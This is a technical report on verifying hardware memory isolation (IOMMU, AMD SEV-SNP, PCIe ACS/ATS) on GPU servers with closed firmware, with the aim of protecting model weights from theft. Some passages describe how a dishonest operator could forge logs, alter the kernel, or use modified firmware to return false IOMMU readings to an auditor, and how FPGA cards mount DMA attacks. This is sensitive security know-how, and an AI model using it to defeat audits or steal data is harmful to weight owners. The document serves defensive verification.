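# Verifying hardware isolation on AI servers with closed firmware

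## Memory isolation on an AI server and the firmware that sets it up

An AI server is a computer with several accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), that trains or runs large machine-learning models. The most valuable data on it are the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model can do. Memory isolation uses hardware to protect those weights from other software and devices in the same machine. It has three main parts: an input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits what devices can read; memory protection that the processor enforces on software; and the accelerator's own separation of its memory from the rest of the server. Much of this protection must be set up at every boot, largely by firmware, the software stored on the board or in a chip that runs before or beneath the operating system. Most server firmware is closed, so the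 owner receives a binary without source code and needs some way other than reading the code to check whether the protection matches the manual.

RAND (2024) explained that an attacker who steals a frontier model's weights avoids having to train the model, which takes data, algorithms and a great deal of computing. The attacker needs only the model's architecture and enough computing to run it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It said that frontier models' weights take up terabytes, which makes bulk copying easier to notice. It also graded defences on five security levels, and a later standard was named after the highest, SL5.

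### An example server

NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes the machine used here as a running example, a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two 64-core AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, each with about 96 GB of memory. It also has a BlueField-3 (a network card with its own processor and operating system), five other network adapters and several solid-state drives. Not counting the drives, fourteen of these devices can address main memory. A separate management computer on the board, called the baseboard management controller (BMC), controls power and firmware. Dell's version is iDRAC. NVIDIA's validated machines had about 1.5 TB of main memory, but the example assumes 2 TiB, a power of two, to keep the arithmetic simple.

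NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies single-GPU passthrough for the GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes for the related B200 describe this mode as one GPU for each confidential virtual machine (VM), a VM whose memory the processor protects from the host's own software. A model served by a single confidential VM therefore has to fit in 96 GB, well short of the terabytes RAND had in mind.

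### Where the weights are readable

NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists three places where the encrypted weights can be stored: in the VM's disk image, on encrypted storage that the VM mounts, or on a remote service from which the VM fetches them after boot. In each case, the drives and the network carry only ciphertext. After the VM starts, it requests the decryption key. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the key is released only after successful attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of its identity, the software it started and some of its settings, and a remote party checks that statement. The weights first exist in plaintext on the machine when software inside the VM decrypts them with this key.

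*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential VMs, puts the boundary between plaintext and encrypted data at the edge of the processor package. A VM's data are plaintext in registers and caches. Encryption engines in the memory controller encrypt the data on the way to the memory chips, using a key unique to that VM.

The weights then have to reach the GPU. The processor's hardware blocks the GPU from accessing a confidential VM's memory, as NVIDIA explained for an earlier GPU, the H100. The driver inside the VM therefore encrypts the weights again and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary shared memory. The GPU fetches the ciphertext from there and decrypts it. The weights are then unencrypted in GPU memory, where the GPU's own confidential-computing mode has to keep the host from accessing them.

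On a server without confidential VMs, host software decrypts the weights into ordinary memory. The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), the administrator and any device with access to that memory can read the weights.

| Location | Ordinary server | Server with confidential VMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drives and network | Ciphertext, if the owner encrypts | Ciphertext |
| Processor registers and caches | Plaintext | Plaintext |
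| Main memory | Readable by host software | Ciphertext under the VM's key |
| Staging buffer for the GPU | Readable by host software | Ciphertext between driver and GPU |
| GPU memory | Plaintext, open to the host's driver | Plaintext, closed to the host |

### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write main memory without the processor copying the data. Drives use it to deliver files, and GPUs use it to collect their input. DMA itself does not check who owns the memory. Without an IOMMU in the path, the memory controller serves any address the device sends, whatever the page contains. A compromised network card could read the weights on an ordinary server by requesting the right addresses.

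The IOMMU is in that path. On an AMD server, each request carries an identifier for the device that sent it. The IOMMU uses the identifier to look up an entry in the device table, a list in main memory that the operating system maintains. The entry points to a set of page tables for that device. If the page tables map the requested address with the right permission, the IOMMU substitutes the physical address and lets the request through. Otherwise, it blocks the request and records a fault.

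Linux can run the IOMMU in two modes. In translation mode, Huang wrote in *An Introduction to IOMMU Infrastructure in the Linux Kernel*, the host's IOMMU driver handles all DMA requests and sets up the page tables for them. In pass-through mode, the address a device sends is the physical address, so a device that the host keeps for itself can reach any of the host's memory. Huang noted that this has the same effect for the host as switching the IOMMU off in the firmware menu, except that the host can still assign a device to a virtual machine, and the IOMMU then confines that device to the machine's own memory. An administrator can therefore truthfully state that the IOMMU is on even when the host's network cards can access all of main memory. According to Huang's 2021 list of defaults, Red Hat Enterprise Linux changed from translation in version 7 to pass-through in version 8, and SUSE's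 server system made the same change.

The operating system also relies on firmware to detect an IOMMU. Board firmware describes the IOMMU hardware in the ACPI tables, a standard format that the operating system reads. According to Huang, the description covers each IOMMU, the devices behind it, and memory ranges with special constraints. If the AMD description is missing, the Linux driver skips initialization. If it lists a range for direct mapping, Linux adds that range to the page tables. An error in closed firmware can therefore remove or weaken the protection without any change to the operating system.

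### Traffic between devices

An IOMMU can check only the traffic that reaches it. Devices in a server communicate over PCI Express (PCIe), which allows peer-to-peer requests, in which one device reads or writes another's memory. Servers with many GPUs often connect them through PCIe switches, which can forward these requests directly from one port to another without passing them through the IOMMU. On an ordinary server, this matters for weights already loaded into GPU memory, because a GPU can make part of that memory accessible to other devices over PCIe.

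PCIe Access Control Services (ACS) is a set of controls on switch ports and on the processor's own ports. One of them makes a switch send requests between devices up to the processor, where the IOMMU can check them. This longer route slows transfers between GPUs, so operators who want fast transfers have a reason to turn this control off. Both firmware and the operating system can change the setting, so a correct value at boot may not last.

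Address Translation Services (ATS) lets a device request address translations from the IOMMU in advance, cache them, and mark later memory requests as already translated. The IOMMU ordinarily does not walk the page tables again for marked requests. Faulty or malicious firmware could cause a device to mark a request whose address never came from the IOMMU, so the isolation of main memory depends partly on the firmware in each network card and GPU that has ATS enabled.

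### Software beneath the operating system

The IOMMU checks memory access by devices but not by code on the processor's own cores. Some of that code is firmware that stays active after boot, and processors have a mode for it called system management mode. A special interrupt, which the operating system cannot block, halts normal execution and switches the cores to handlers in a reserved region of memory. The handlers respond to power events, hardware errors and the like, then return control. During boot, the firmware is supposed to lock this region so that the operating system can neither read nor alter it. The handlers can read ordinary host memory, so a flaw in one of them would expose weights on an ordinary server, however well the administrator had configured the software that runs above the firmware.

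Confidential VMs address this problem by dropping the assumption that lower layers may read higher ones. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. According to Asad and colleagues, the owner of a VM under SEV-SNP has to trust the processor die, its microcode and the firmware of AMD's security processor, the PSP (which AMD now calls the ASP). The owner does not have to trust the hypervisor or any other software on the main cores, including the board firmware and its system management handlers.

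Encryption means these layers can read the VM's memory only as ciphertext, but they could still move or replace that ciphertext. A hypervisor could swap in an old copy of a page or map the VM's address to a different page. SEV-SNP counters this with the reverse map table (RMP), which has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of physical memory. Each entry records which VM owns the page, the address at which the VM should see it, and whether the VM has accepted it. The processor checks the entry whenever a VM accesses a private page and whenever the hypervisor writes to a page. It doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, because encryption already protects against them. If the hypervisor reassigns a page, the "accepted" mark is cleared. The VM's next access to that address then triggers a fault, and the VM should shut down rather than accept the new page.

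The IOMMU applies the RMP to devices as well. A DMA request for a VM's private page fails, while requests for the host's pages and for shared pages succeed, so the weights must go through the bounce buffer to reach the GPU. AMD's newer Trusted I/O extension lets an authenticated device write into private memory directly. The example server has 2 TiB of memory divided into 4 KB pages, so its RMP has about 537 million entries and takes up 8 GiB. The table is stored in main memory, so its integrity depends on whatever first fills it in and on the hardware that routes those first writes to the right place.

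### The closed parts and the order in which they run

A firmware image for an AMD server combines code from AMD and the board maker. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde describe its contents in *FABRICKED*, which presents an attack that depends on this split. AMD writes and signs the PSP firmware. It also supplies AGESA, initialization code that board makers receive as binaries and combine with their own code into the UEFI, the server's main boot firmware. AMD plans to eventually replace AGESA with the open-source openSIL, although openSIL omits some steps, such as memory initialization.

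| Closed part | Supplier | Protection it affects | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMC firmware | Server maker | Which firmware image the server holds, and power; on many boards the BMC is also a PCIe device | From standby power onward |
| PSP firmware | AMD, signed | Routing of main memory; later the VM keys, the RMP and attestation | Before the main cores, then on request |
| AGESA | AMD | Low-level setup, including the routing of addresses | Inside the UEFI |
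| Board maker's UEFI code | Board maker | System management mode, the ACPI description of the IOMMU, menu settings | After the PSP wakes a core |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Access to GPU memory | At GPU start and during operation |

Intel servers divide the work similarly. Intel's Firmware Support Package does what AGESA does, while signed Intel modules and a management engine in the chipset do part of the PSP's job. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's checks but dropped the idea because Intel has not documented the mechanism. NVIDIA's GPUs pose a similar obstacle because the driver communicates with closed firmware on the card. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of GPU confidential computing, describes the proprietary components as a continuing difficulty.

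On the example server the boot runs roughly as follows.

1. The BMC starts on standby power and switches on the rest of the machine.
2. The PSP starts before any main core. It prepares the memory controllers, sets the rules that route requests to main memory, and wakes one core.
3. That core runs the UEFI, which starts the other cores, sets the routing for addresses that belong to devices, registers the system management handlers, reserves memory for the RMP and writes the ACPI tables. It notifies the PSP that it has finished and passes control to the boot loader.
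4. Linux initializes the IOMMU, checks whether the IOMMU's configuration permits SEV-SNP, and enables host support for it.
5. The PSP initializes SEV-SNP and writes the first contents of the RMP.
6. The host puts each GPU into confidential-computing mode and assigns it to a VM, whose initial contents the PSP measures, meaning that it records a cryptographic hash of them.

Even in the open part, steps can run in the wrong order. *x86/sev*, a change to Linux, fixed a bug where the kernel's virtualization module, when built into the kernel, started before step 4 had finished and broke SEV-SNP. An outsider could see that fault by reading the code, but can't do the same for steps 1 to 3, which finish before the operating system can inspect anything.

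### Documented, requested, reported and in force

Discussions of a server's protection often get confused because "the configuration" can mean four things. The documented configuration is what manuals and vendor profiles describe. The requested configuration is what an administrator selects in the firmware menu and on the kernel's command line. The reported configuration is what firmware, logs and attestation reports indicate. The configuration in force is the protection the hardware actually applies when memory is accessed, and only it protects the weights.

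The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) described firmware that reported DMA protection as active without having properly initialized the IOMMU. Until the operating system loaded, someone with physical access could plug in a PCIe device and read or alter memory. ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI had affected boards. AMI, which supplies UEFI code to many board makers, said the fault was not in its own code. Supermicro reported that its firmware was unaffected, and Dell's status was listed as "unknown", so the notice does not establish whether the example server is affected. ASUS told customers to install new firmware and then select full protection in the setup menu, because the update alone did not complete the fix.

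The documents for the example server also contain a discrepancy. NVIDIA's profile template lists SEV-SNP as enabled and, in the same field, a kernel option that requests IOMMU pass-through mode. SUSE's *Enhancing virtual machine security with AMD SEV-SNP* requires pass-through to be off, because devices could otherwise reach an encrypted VM's memory. In *x86/CPU/AMD*, a change to the Linux kernel, Petkov (2024) called the option incompatible with SEV-SNP. Kernel code revised by Hegde (2024) states that the device-table entry must use real page tables, and it logs an error if the IOMMU is off or in pass-through mode. Broadcom's *IOMMU Configuration Restrictions on AMD EPYC (Zen 3 to Zen 5)* likewise states that VMware's hypervisor cannot select pass-through once SEV-SNP is enabled in the firmware menu.

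Yet NVIDIA presents the machine as validated, with SEV-SNP visible to the host kernel. Perhaps the validated machines ran without the option, or their kernel handled it differently from the 2024 code. The most likely explanation is that the line was copied from a general-purpose GPU setup, but that is a guess. The papers don't contain enough information to settle the question, but someone with access to a running machine could.

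The same field labels the EPYC 9555 "Genoa", a name NVIDIA elsewhere uses for the 9004 series. AMD's *New EPYC processors deliver record breaking performance and efficiency* (2024) gives the 9005 series the name "Turin", and Technical City's *EPYC 9555* lists this processor under that name. The discrepancy matters when someone checks an attestation report, because SUSE's procedure has the user name the processor generation when fetching AMD's certificates. NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* describes such profiles as valid at a point in time and has the host check the IOMMU, memory encryption and GPU firmware before each launch, though the result of that check is also a reported configuration.

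### Who is asking

How useful a piece of evidence is depends on who needs it. The first case is an honest operator who owns the machine and wants to know whether its firmware is faulty. This operator has full access, including administrator rights, the firmware menu and physical access to the hardware. The danger is a mistake, such as a wrong default, a bug in a closed module or a manual for the wrong processor. Kernel logs are useful here because nobody has a motive to forge them, and the operator only has to work out which entries repeat what closed firmware supplied. If doubt remains, the operator can attach a test device and try a forbidden access.

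An outside auditor who cannot trust the operator can verify much less. A typical example is a model provider that sends weights to a customer's own premises and wants to keep control of them, which is the case NVIDIA designed its reference architecture for. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the platform operator control of the host, the firmware rollout and the launch of VMs, but the operator is not trusted with unencrypted weights or keys. Every log or screenshot the auditor receives has passed through software that the operator could have altered, so the kernel message that reassures an honest operator is almost no evidence to the auditor. The auditor is left mainly with evidence signed by the hardware, using keys the operator cannot extract, and tests that the auditor controls from end to end.

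NVIDIA's design relies on the signed evidence. The parties agree on expected measurements and a policy for releasing keys, and they usually do not need to read each other's source code, though NVIDIA says high-assurance deployments may still need source review. The threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks. Asad and colleagues point out that this is awkward in the cloud, where the threat model assumes that a company may attack through the hypervisor it operates but will leave the chips and memory bus it hosts alone. An auditor may find that division hard to maintain when the same staff have both administrator access and physical access to the machines.

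## What the running server reports about its own configuration

An honest operator can learn a lot about the memory protection without inspecting any firmware. The table lists the available readings from weakest to strongest. Each reading is only as trustworthy as the code or component that supplied it.

| Reading | What supplies it | What it establishes on an honest host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware menu | UEFI code | Someone saved this choice |
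| ACPI tables | UEFI code | Which IOMMUs, devices and memory exceptions the firmware disclosed |
| Kernel boot messages | Linux, partly repeating firmware | Which set-up steps Linux completed |
| IOMMU groups and domain types | Linux's own records | Which devices Linux treats as one unit, and the policy it chose for them |
| ACS and ATS settings | Registers in switches and devices | Which route requests between devices take, and which devices may send pre-translated addresses |
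| IOMMU status registers | The IOMMU | Whether each unit is translating requests |
| Full walk of the IOMMU's tables | Main memory, found through the registers | Which pages each device may reach at that moment |

### Menu settings and firmware tables

Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* (2026) instructs the administrator of an AMD machine to turn on memory encryption, SEV-SNP, RMP coverage and the IOMMU, across two menu pages. AMD's host guide lists the same settings under different headings and warns that menus vary between vendors. A screenshot of the menu proves that someone saved the settings, but the firmware may not have applied them.

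The ACPI tables give the first sign that the IOMMU option is on. Huang explained that when the administrator turns it off, the firmware leaves the IOMMU's description, called DMAR on Intel and IVRS on AMD, out of these tables.

Linux verifies the IVRS's checksum before using the table. This catches corruption, but firmware that writes a wrong table also computes a valid checksum for it. Linux can also catch some contradictions. For example, the AMD driver in Linux 6.19.6 checks that the table includes a particular interrupt controller. If that entry is missing, the driver logs an error, turns off interrupt remapping (the IOMMU function that checks interrupts from devices) and continues. An IOMMU missing from the table is harder to detect, because Linux uses the same table to find the IOMMUs.

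The tables also contain exceptions to the protection. Firmware keeps using some devices while the operating system runs. The Linux kernel's *x86 IOMMU Support* cites USB devices that the firmware uses to emulate a PS/2 keyboard. Their DMA would fail once translation starts, so Intel firmware lists the memory they need in reserved-region entries, and the operating system is expected to map each region to itself. AMD's table has similar entries for memory used by system management mode, firmware and hardware.

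Each exception lets a device access a region of memory at the request of closed firmware. The kernel's sample Intel log shows two such regions, of 12 KB and 10 MB. Linux also lists these regions for each group of devices, although the list may be incomplete, according to the Linux kernel documentation. An operator should ask the server maker about any region that covers gigabytes of ordinary memory or belongs to a network card.

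### Boot messages

Some lines in a boot log repeat what the firmware supplied, while others record what Linux itself did. On an Intel server, the line listing a DMAR table shows only that the firmware provided one. A later line recording that Linux is using the DMAR IOMMU is better evidence. On an AMD server, the useful line gives the default domain type, which is "Translated" when device requests go through page tables, though individual devices can use a different type.

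For SEV-SNP, Linux prints the location of the RMP, and the operator can check the table's size. AMD's guide reproduces a log in which a 512 MiB segment covers 128 GiB of memory, the same ratio as the example server's 8 GiB table for 2 TiB. Hailu's log from an Intel machine with about 2 TiB of memory has a comparable line, in which Linux allocates about 8 GiB for TDX's own page records. An RMP of the right size shows that enough memory was set aside, but not what the PSP wrote there.

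The log also gives the SEV-SNP firmware version. NVIDIA's *Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires version 1.55 or later for the example server. The logged version comes from the PSP, so the closed firmware is reporting its own version.

The IOMMU may not be enforcing the RMP even when a log line reports SEV-SNP as enabled. This can happen if IOMMU set-up fails after Linux has switched on host support for SEV-SNP, which a comment in the source describes as a "half-baked state". Linux prints a warning but keeps SEV-SNP marked as supported because all memory should still belong to the hypervisor. A search of the log for only the word "enabled" could miss the warning.

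Fault messages are the strongest evidence in the log. When the IOMMU blocks a request, Linux logs the device and the reason, so the hardware must have refused at least one access. A log without faults could come from a machine whose devices made only permitted requests or from one whose IOMMU was off. Only a deliberate access test would distinguish the two cases.

### Groups, domain types and PCIe settings

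Linux puts devices in the same IOMMU group unless it can confirm that all traffic between them passes through the IOMMU. On the example server, no two of the eight GPUs should share a group, because each may be assigned to a different VM. If a device has no group, Linux has not found an IOMMU for it, which can indicate an omission in the firmware's table.

Each group has a domain type, and three types are relevant here. With "DMA", the IOMMU translates every request. "DMA-FQ" does the same but removes old translations in batches, so for a short time a device may still reach a buffer that its driver has finished with. "Identity" is pass-through for that group, which the kernel documentation describes as "Maximum performance but zero protection." A privileged user can change the type on a running machine after detaching the device's driver, so a reading taken at boot may no longer be accurate.

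The domain type that the kernel reports can differ from what the hardware enforces, as in a bug that Damato, in *iommu/amd*, fixed in March 2026. Linux had refused to switch a group to identity, a setting with no protection, on a machine with SEV-SNP, but a later rewrite of the code bypassed that refusal. An administrator could then make the change and reattach the driver. When the device attempted DMA, the IOMMU rejected its device-table entry as illegal, and in Damato's example the network card failed to start. Damato's fix restored the refusal. The mismatch exposed nothing in this case, but an inspector who read only the domain type would have concluded that no protection was in force when the hardware was blocking the device.

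The PCIe settings are closer to the hardware. Each switch port has its own ACS bits, and an inspector has to read them at every port between two GPUs, because one permissive switch is enough to let the GPUs communicate directly. Linux requests ACS during boot when it finds AMD's IOMMU table, but the request has no effect on a switch that lacks the feature. According to the kernel documentation for Intel's IOMMU, peer-to-peer requests are not translated. Linux therefore avoids giving out DMA addresses that overlap with device memory, which prevents accidents but does not stop a malicious device from choosing such an address.

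The ATS bit shows which devices may send pre-translated addresses, but not whether their firmware uses that permission honestly.

### Status registers and the full table walk

The IOMMU's registers show whether it is translating. For Intel hardware, the Linux kernel has debug files that print each unit's registers. The inspector has to read the status register, where the hardware records the result of requests that software writes to the command register. In the sample output in the Linux kernel documentation, the command register reads as zero even though the status register shows translation on. A server may have several IOMMUs, and one that is off leaves every device behind it unrestricted, so the inspector has to check them all.

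These registers mostly reflect what the operating system did. On AMD machines, Linux normally disables any IOMMU that the firmware left running, builds new tables and enables the hardware again, except when the kernel was started to save data after a crash. A correct status register at this point is therefore good evidence of what Linux did, but it provides almost no evidence about the firmware that ran earlier.

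Translation can also be on without restricting anything. Broadcom described such a case in VMware's hypervisor. With SEV-SNP enabled, the hypervisor can't bypass the IOMMU, so it builds page tables for its default domain that map each address to itself. The status register would show translation on, even though a device with a complete table of this kind could request any address in the host's memory. The RMP would still stop the device from reaching a confidential VM's private pages, but the host's own data have no such protection.

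To rule this out, the inspector has to walk the tables:

1. Read the registers of each IOMMU to find its device table (Intel calls the equivalent structures root and context tables).
2. For every device, read the table entry and check whether it points to page tables, blocks the device or lets requests through untranslated.
3. Follow the page tables down to the last level and list the physical memory they map, with read and write permissions.
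4. Compare the list with the buffers the drivers currently use and the exceptions the firmware requested.

On the example server, a device confined to its own buffers should have mappings for only a tiny part of the 2 TiB of memory. To check this, the inspector has to add up the memory mapped, because the size of the page tables is a poor guide to how much the device can reach. AMD's IOMMU supports several page sizes, including 4 KB, 2 MB and 1 GB, and 2,048 entries for 1 GB pages would cover all of the memory.

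Walking the IOMMU's translation tables in main memory comes closer to showing the configuration in force than any other reading in this section, but it has gaps. Drivers map memory before a transfer and unmap it afterwards, so the tables change while the inspector reads them. The IOMMU and devices with ATS also cache translations, and the walk doesn't show cached translations that remain after their table entries are removed. It also can't detect requests that bypass the IOMMU or show that the hardware enforces the tables.

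### CHIPSEC and other checkers

CHIPSEC is an open-source tool that reads a platform's security settings directly from the hardware and compares many of them with safe values. When an Intel developer proposed adding debug files to the Linux kernel, Yves-Alexis (2018) recommended CHIPSEC on the kernel mailing list. The proposed files could at first print registers but not walk page tables, while CHIPSEC could already print the configuration of Intel's IOMMU, including its page tables. Yves-Alexis still thought the kernel files would be useful because they would always match the running kernel.

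Using both the kernel's files and CHIPSEC helps an inspector because the kernel and CHIPSEC interpret the hardware separately, so a mistake in one may show up as a disagreement between them. On the example server, the operator would first have to check how much of AMD's IOMMU CHIPSEC covers, since Yves-Alexis was describing Intel's.

CHIPSEC also runs from the UEFI shell, a command line available before the operating system starts. From there it could read the IOMMU as the firmware left it, before Linux resets anything. Its manual, CHIPSEC (2024), warns against using it on production systems because of the security risks. A sensible operator would run it on a spare server set up with the same firmware and settings, but this would not show whether the production server matches the spare.

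AMD's guide recommends a narrower checker called snphost, which tests whether the processor, menu settings and firmware versions meet the requirements for SEV-SNP. It helps find a forgotten setting. A pass means the machine is ready to run confidential VMs, but the operator still has to examine what each device can reach.

### The example server and its pass-through option

The published profile for the example server combines SEV-SNP with two kernel options, `amd_iommu=on` and `iommu=pt`. The second option makes pass-through the default. Dunlap's May 2026 documentation patch, *iommu*, added the option's missing description to the kernel's list of parameters.

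Linux does not allow SEV-SNP with IOMMU pass-through. In version 6.19.6, the AMD driver checks the IOMMU before it enables SEV-SNP on the host. If the IOMMU is off or pass-through is the default, the driver logs a warning and disables host support for SEV-SNP. The driver also requires a particular page-table format and an IOMMU that supports SEV-SNP. It sets up the RMP only if these checks pass. An administrator who boots with `iommu=pt` therefore loses SEV-SNP. The machine still starts normally, and the warning is easy to overlook until a confidential VM fails to launch.

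The restriction comes from AMD's IOMMU hardware, which prohibits the device-table setting that pass-through uses once SEV-SNP is active. Suthikulpanit (2022) made Linux reject pass-through for individual devices. Hegde, in *iommu/amd*, then fixed a case where Linux itself selected pass-through for certain devices on a SEV-SNP machine and failed to register them. Roth proposed the start-up check in January 2024. NVIDIA's profile recommends kernel 6.14 or 6.17 and later, all newer than Roth's patch. The 2024 code and version 6.19.6 both reject pass-through with SEV-SNP, so a difference in mainline Linux probably doesn't explain the profile.

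The profile's other option, `amd_iommu=on`, has no effect, whereas the option discussed above disables the protection named beside it. The 6.19.6 driver doesn't recognize "on" as a value for `amd_iommu`. Linux would log it as an unknown option and continue, because it uses AMD's IOMMU by default when the firmware describes one.

This strengthens the suspicion that someone copied the line from a general guide to GPU passthrough. Hailu's instructions for a similar machine, with fifth-generation EPYC processors and kernel 6.14, contain neither option, and the log shows SEV-SNP enabled. NVIDIA's validation tests for the Dell machine include booting a confidential VM and completing attestation. If those tests passed on an unmodified kernel, pass-through cannot have been the default at the time. A modified kernel or a later option that overrode the first could also explain the result.

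Deleting `iommu=pt` may not be enough, because a kernel build option described in LKDDb, a database of kernel settings, makes pass-through the default. SUSE ships version 15 SP7 of its server system with this default and tells administrators to add `iommu=nopt` for SEV-SNP. SUSE describes this step as disabling the IOMMU configuration, although the option turns translation on. An operator of the example server should set translation explicitly, then check the command line the kernel received, the default domain type and the SEV-SNP messages.

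### Firmware that reported protection it had not set up

The clearest public case of a false reading is an IOMMU flaw in which the firmware reported DMA protection that it had not set up early in the boot. The CERT Coordination Center published the flaw on 17 December 2025 as note VU#382314, with a separate identifier for each of the four affected board makers. The Hacker News listed the chipsets.

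| Identifier | Board maker | Chipsets on affected boards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-11901 | ASUS | Intel Z490, W480, B460, H410, Z590, B560, H510, Z690, B660, W680, Z790, B760, W790 |
| CVE-2025-14302 | GIGABYTE | Intel Z890, W880, Q870, B860, H810, Z790, B760, Z690, Q670, B660, H610, W790; AMD X870E, X870, B850, B840, X670, B650, A620, A620A, TRX50 |
| CVE-2025-14303 | MSI | Intel 600 and 700 series |
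| CVE-2025-14304 | ASRock, ASRock Rack, ASRock Industrial | Intel 500, 600, 700 and 800 series |

Most of these chipsets are for desktops, and W790 and TRX50 are for workstations. ASRock Rack sells server boards, but none of the listed chipsets belongs to an EPYC server like the example. That is weak reassurance, because the list covers only makers that CERT marked as affected. CERT listed the status of the server makers Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Fujitsu, and of the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as "unknown", and had received no statement from any of them. Acer, HP, Getac, Gamma Tech, Toshiba and Fsas Technologies, which has taken over Fujitsu's European entry, had the same status. The CERT Coordination Center last revised its record on 22 December 2025.

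The "not affected" statuses also need scrutiny. Supermicro said its firmware was unaffected by the ASUS and GIGABYTE identifiers, and CERT listed its status for the other two identifiers as unknown. AMD said it was not impacted, and Intel, Insyde and Phoenix were also listed as "not affected". In a statement dated 9 October, the day CERT notified it, AMI said that the issue lay outside its code and that it had contacted manufacturers but had not needed to assist them. AMI's statement is consistent with four makers each having their own identifier, but an outsider cannot check it without the source code of both AMI and the board makers.

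All four makers prepared firmware updates. After updating, ASUS customers have to select full protection in the menu. GIGABYTE told CERT that updates were available for boards including TRX50 models, but The Hacker News reported that the TRX50 fix was planned for the first quarter of 2026. Owners of TRX50 boards can check the download page for their exact model.

Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of Riot Games, a video game company, found the flaw while working on Vanguard, its anti-cheat software. Some players cheat with PCIe cards that read the game's memory by DMA. In Riot's account of the discovery, Al-Sharifi explained that such a card could inject code before Vanguard started. Riot credits the finding to the Vanguard team's research but does not describe the method. Vanguard can require affected players to update their firmware, but it might identify them from a list of vulnerable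 versions rather than by observing the IOMMU during boot. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the original detection from what Riot has published.

A check made from the operating system can pass on an affected board because the flaw occurs earlier in the boot process. PCIe devices can issue requests while the firmware is still running, and on these boards no working IOMMU restricts them at that stage. The operating system then loads, builds its own tables and enables the IOMMU, after which the status registers and a table walk can both be correct without showing that the IOMMU was off earlier. The fault log doesn't show this either, because an IOMMU that is off blocks and records nothing.

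The weights are not in memory during this window, because software decrypts them later. But the device could alter the boot loader or kernel, which on an ordinary server will later handle the weights. SEV-SNP is designed to withstand a hostile kernel on the host, so a confidential VM should be better protected against this. However, the altered kernel would also produce the operator's readings.

### When the host is dishonest

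An auditor who distrusts the operator cannot assume that the server's reports are genuine. The simplest forgery is to edit a log before sending it. A more careful operator could modify the kernel so that its debug files return the expected register values, or so that the list of domain types leaves out a network card. An independent tool such as CHIPSEC does not solve this, because on Linux it reaches the hardware through a driver inside the operator's kernel, and that kernel can change what the tool receives.

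An auditor could ask to start the server from a trusted disk, which replaces the operator's kernel but leaves the operator's firmware and BMC in place. Modified firmware could start a small hypervisor before the auditor's system loads, intercept that system's reads of the IOMMU's registers and return false values. The auditor would then begin the table walk at a false address and inspect tables that the real IOMMU never uses. Doing this convincingly would take considerable skill, but weights worth many millions of dollars give an operator reason to try. Even an accurate result would cover only that session, and the operator could restart the server with other settings after the auditor left.

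If the menu, the log and the table walk match, an honest operator has good reason to think that Linux configured the IOMMU as intended. But the auditor learns only that the operator's account is consistent, because the operator controls all three sources.

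## Tests that attempt memory accesses which should be blocked

An auditor can test the IOMMU by plugging in a device, having it request memory it is not allowed to access, and recording whether the request fails. The auditor owns the device and keeps its record, so the operator's kernel cannot edit the result. Unlike inspecting the IOMMU's tables, this test also shows how the hardware behaves.

### The test device

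Testers usually use a PCIe card with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can program. Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues built one for *Thunderclap* (2019), a study of how well operating systems used the IOMMU. Their card could send any PCIe packet to any address. When it requested a read, it received either the data or an error marked "Unsupported Request", which meant it had no permission. The team open-sourced the design, partly to help vendors evaluate their own products, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019).

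A basic test takes five steps.

1. Software on the host fills two pages of memory with different random patterns. It lets the card use one of them as a buffer and keeps the other closed.
2. The card reads the permitted page and should get the right pattern.
3. The card tries to read the closed page and should get an error.
4. The card tries to write to the closed page. A device gets no reply to a memory write, so the host software has to check afterwards whether the pattern changed.
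5. The tester compares the card's record with the faults that the IOMMU logged.

Step 2 is a positive control, an access that must succeed before the refusals count as evidence of isolation. A read can also fail because the card is broken or because the port above it is not yet forwarding memory requests. If the log shows a fault with the right device and address, the IOMMU blocked the request. Without such a fault, something else may have blocked it, or the logging may not work.

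With translation on, sending the closed page's physical address tests only whether that address leads to the same physical page. This would catch pass-through mode and page tables that map every address to itself. But the card might still reach the closed page through another address, and to check for that, the tester would have to search for the page's pattern.

Each result applies to one device in one slot, because each of the example server's fourteen or more devices has its own entry in the IOMMU's device table. To test the protection around a network card, the tester has to put the test card in its place and make it report the same model, so that Linux loads the same driver. Markettos and colleagues imitated an Intel network card this way by running a software emulation of it on the FPGA's processor. Imitating a GPU or a BlueField-3 well enough for its driver to work would be far harder.

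If a test reads memory that should be blocked and gets back the expected pattern, that is close to proof that isolation has failed, whoever runs the machine. A refused read is much weaker evidence that isolation works if the auditor distrusts the operator, because the operator's software chose the blocked page and reported its address, and the result covers only that session.

### Boot phases and resets

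The protection changes several times between power-on and normal operation, so the tester has to repeat the test in each phase.

| Phase | Forbidden access | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware running, with DMA protection selected | Pages outside the buffers the firmware gave the card | Blocked |
| Handover from firmware to Linux | The same pages, requested continuously | Blocked without a gap |
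| Linux running, no driver for the card | Any page outside a listed exception | Blocked and logged |
| Linux running, driver attached | Pages next to the card's buffers | Blocked and logged, while the buffers stay readable |
| SEV-SNP active | A confidential VM's private page | Blocked, while the VM's shared pages stay readable |
| After a restart | A page that held a pattern before the restart | Blocked, or the pattern is gone |

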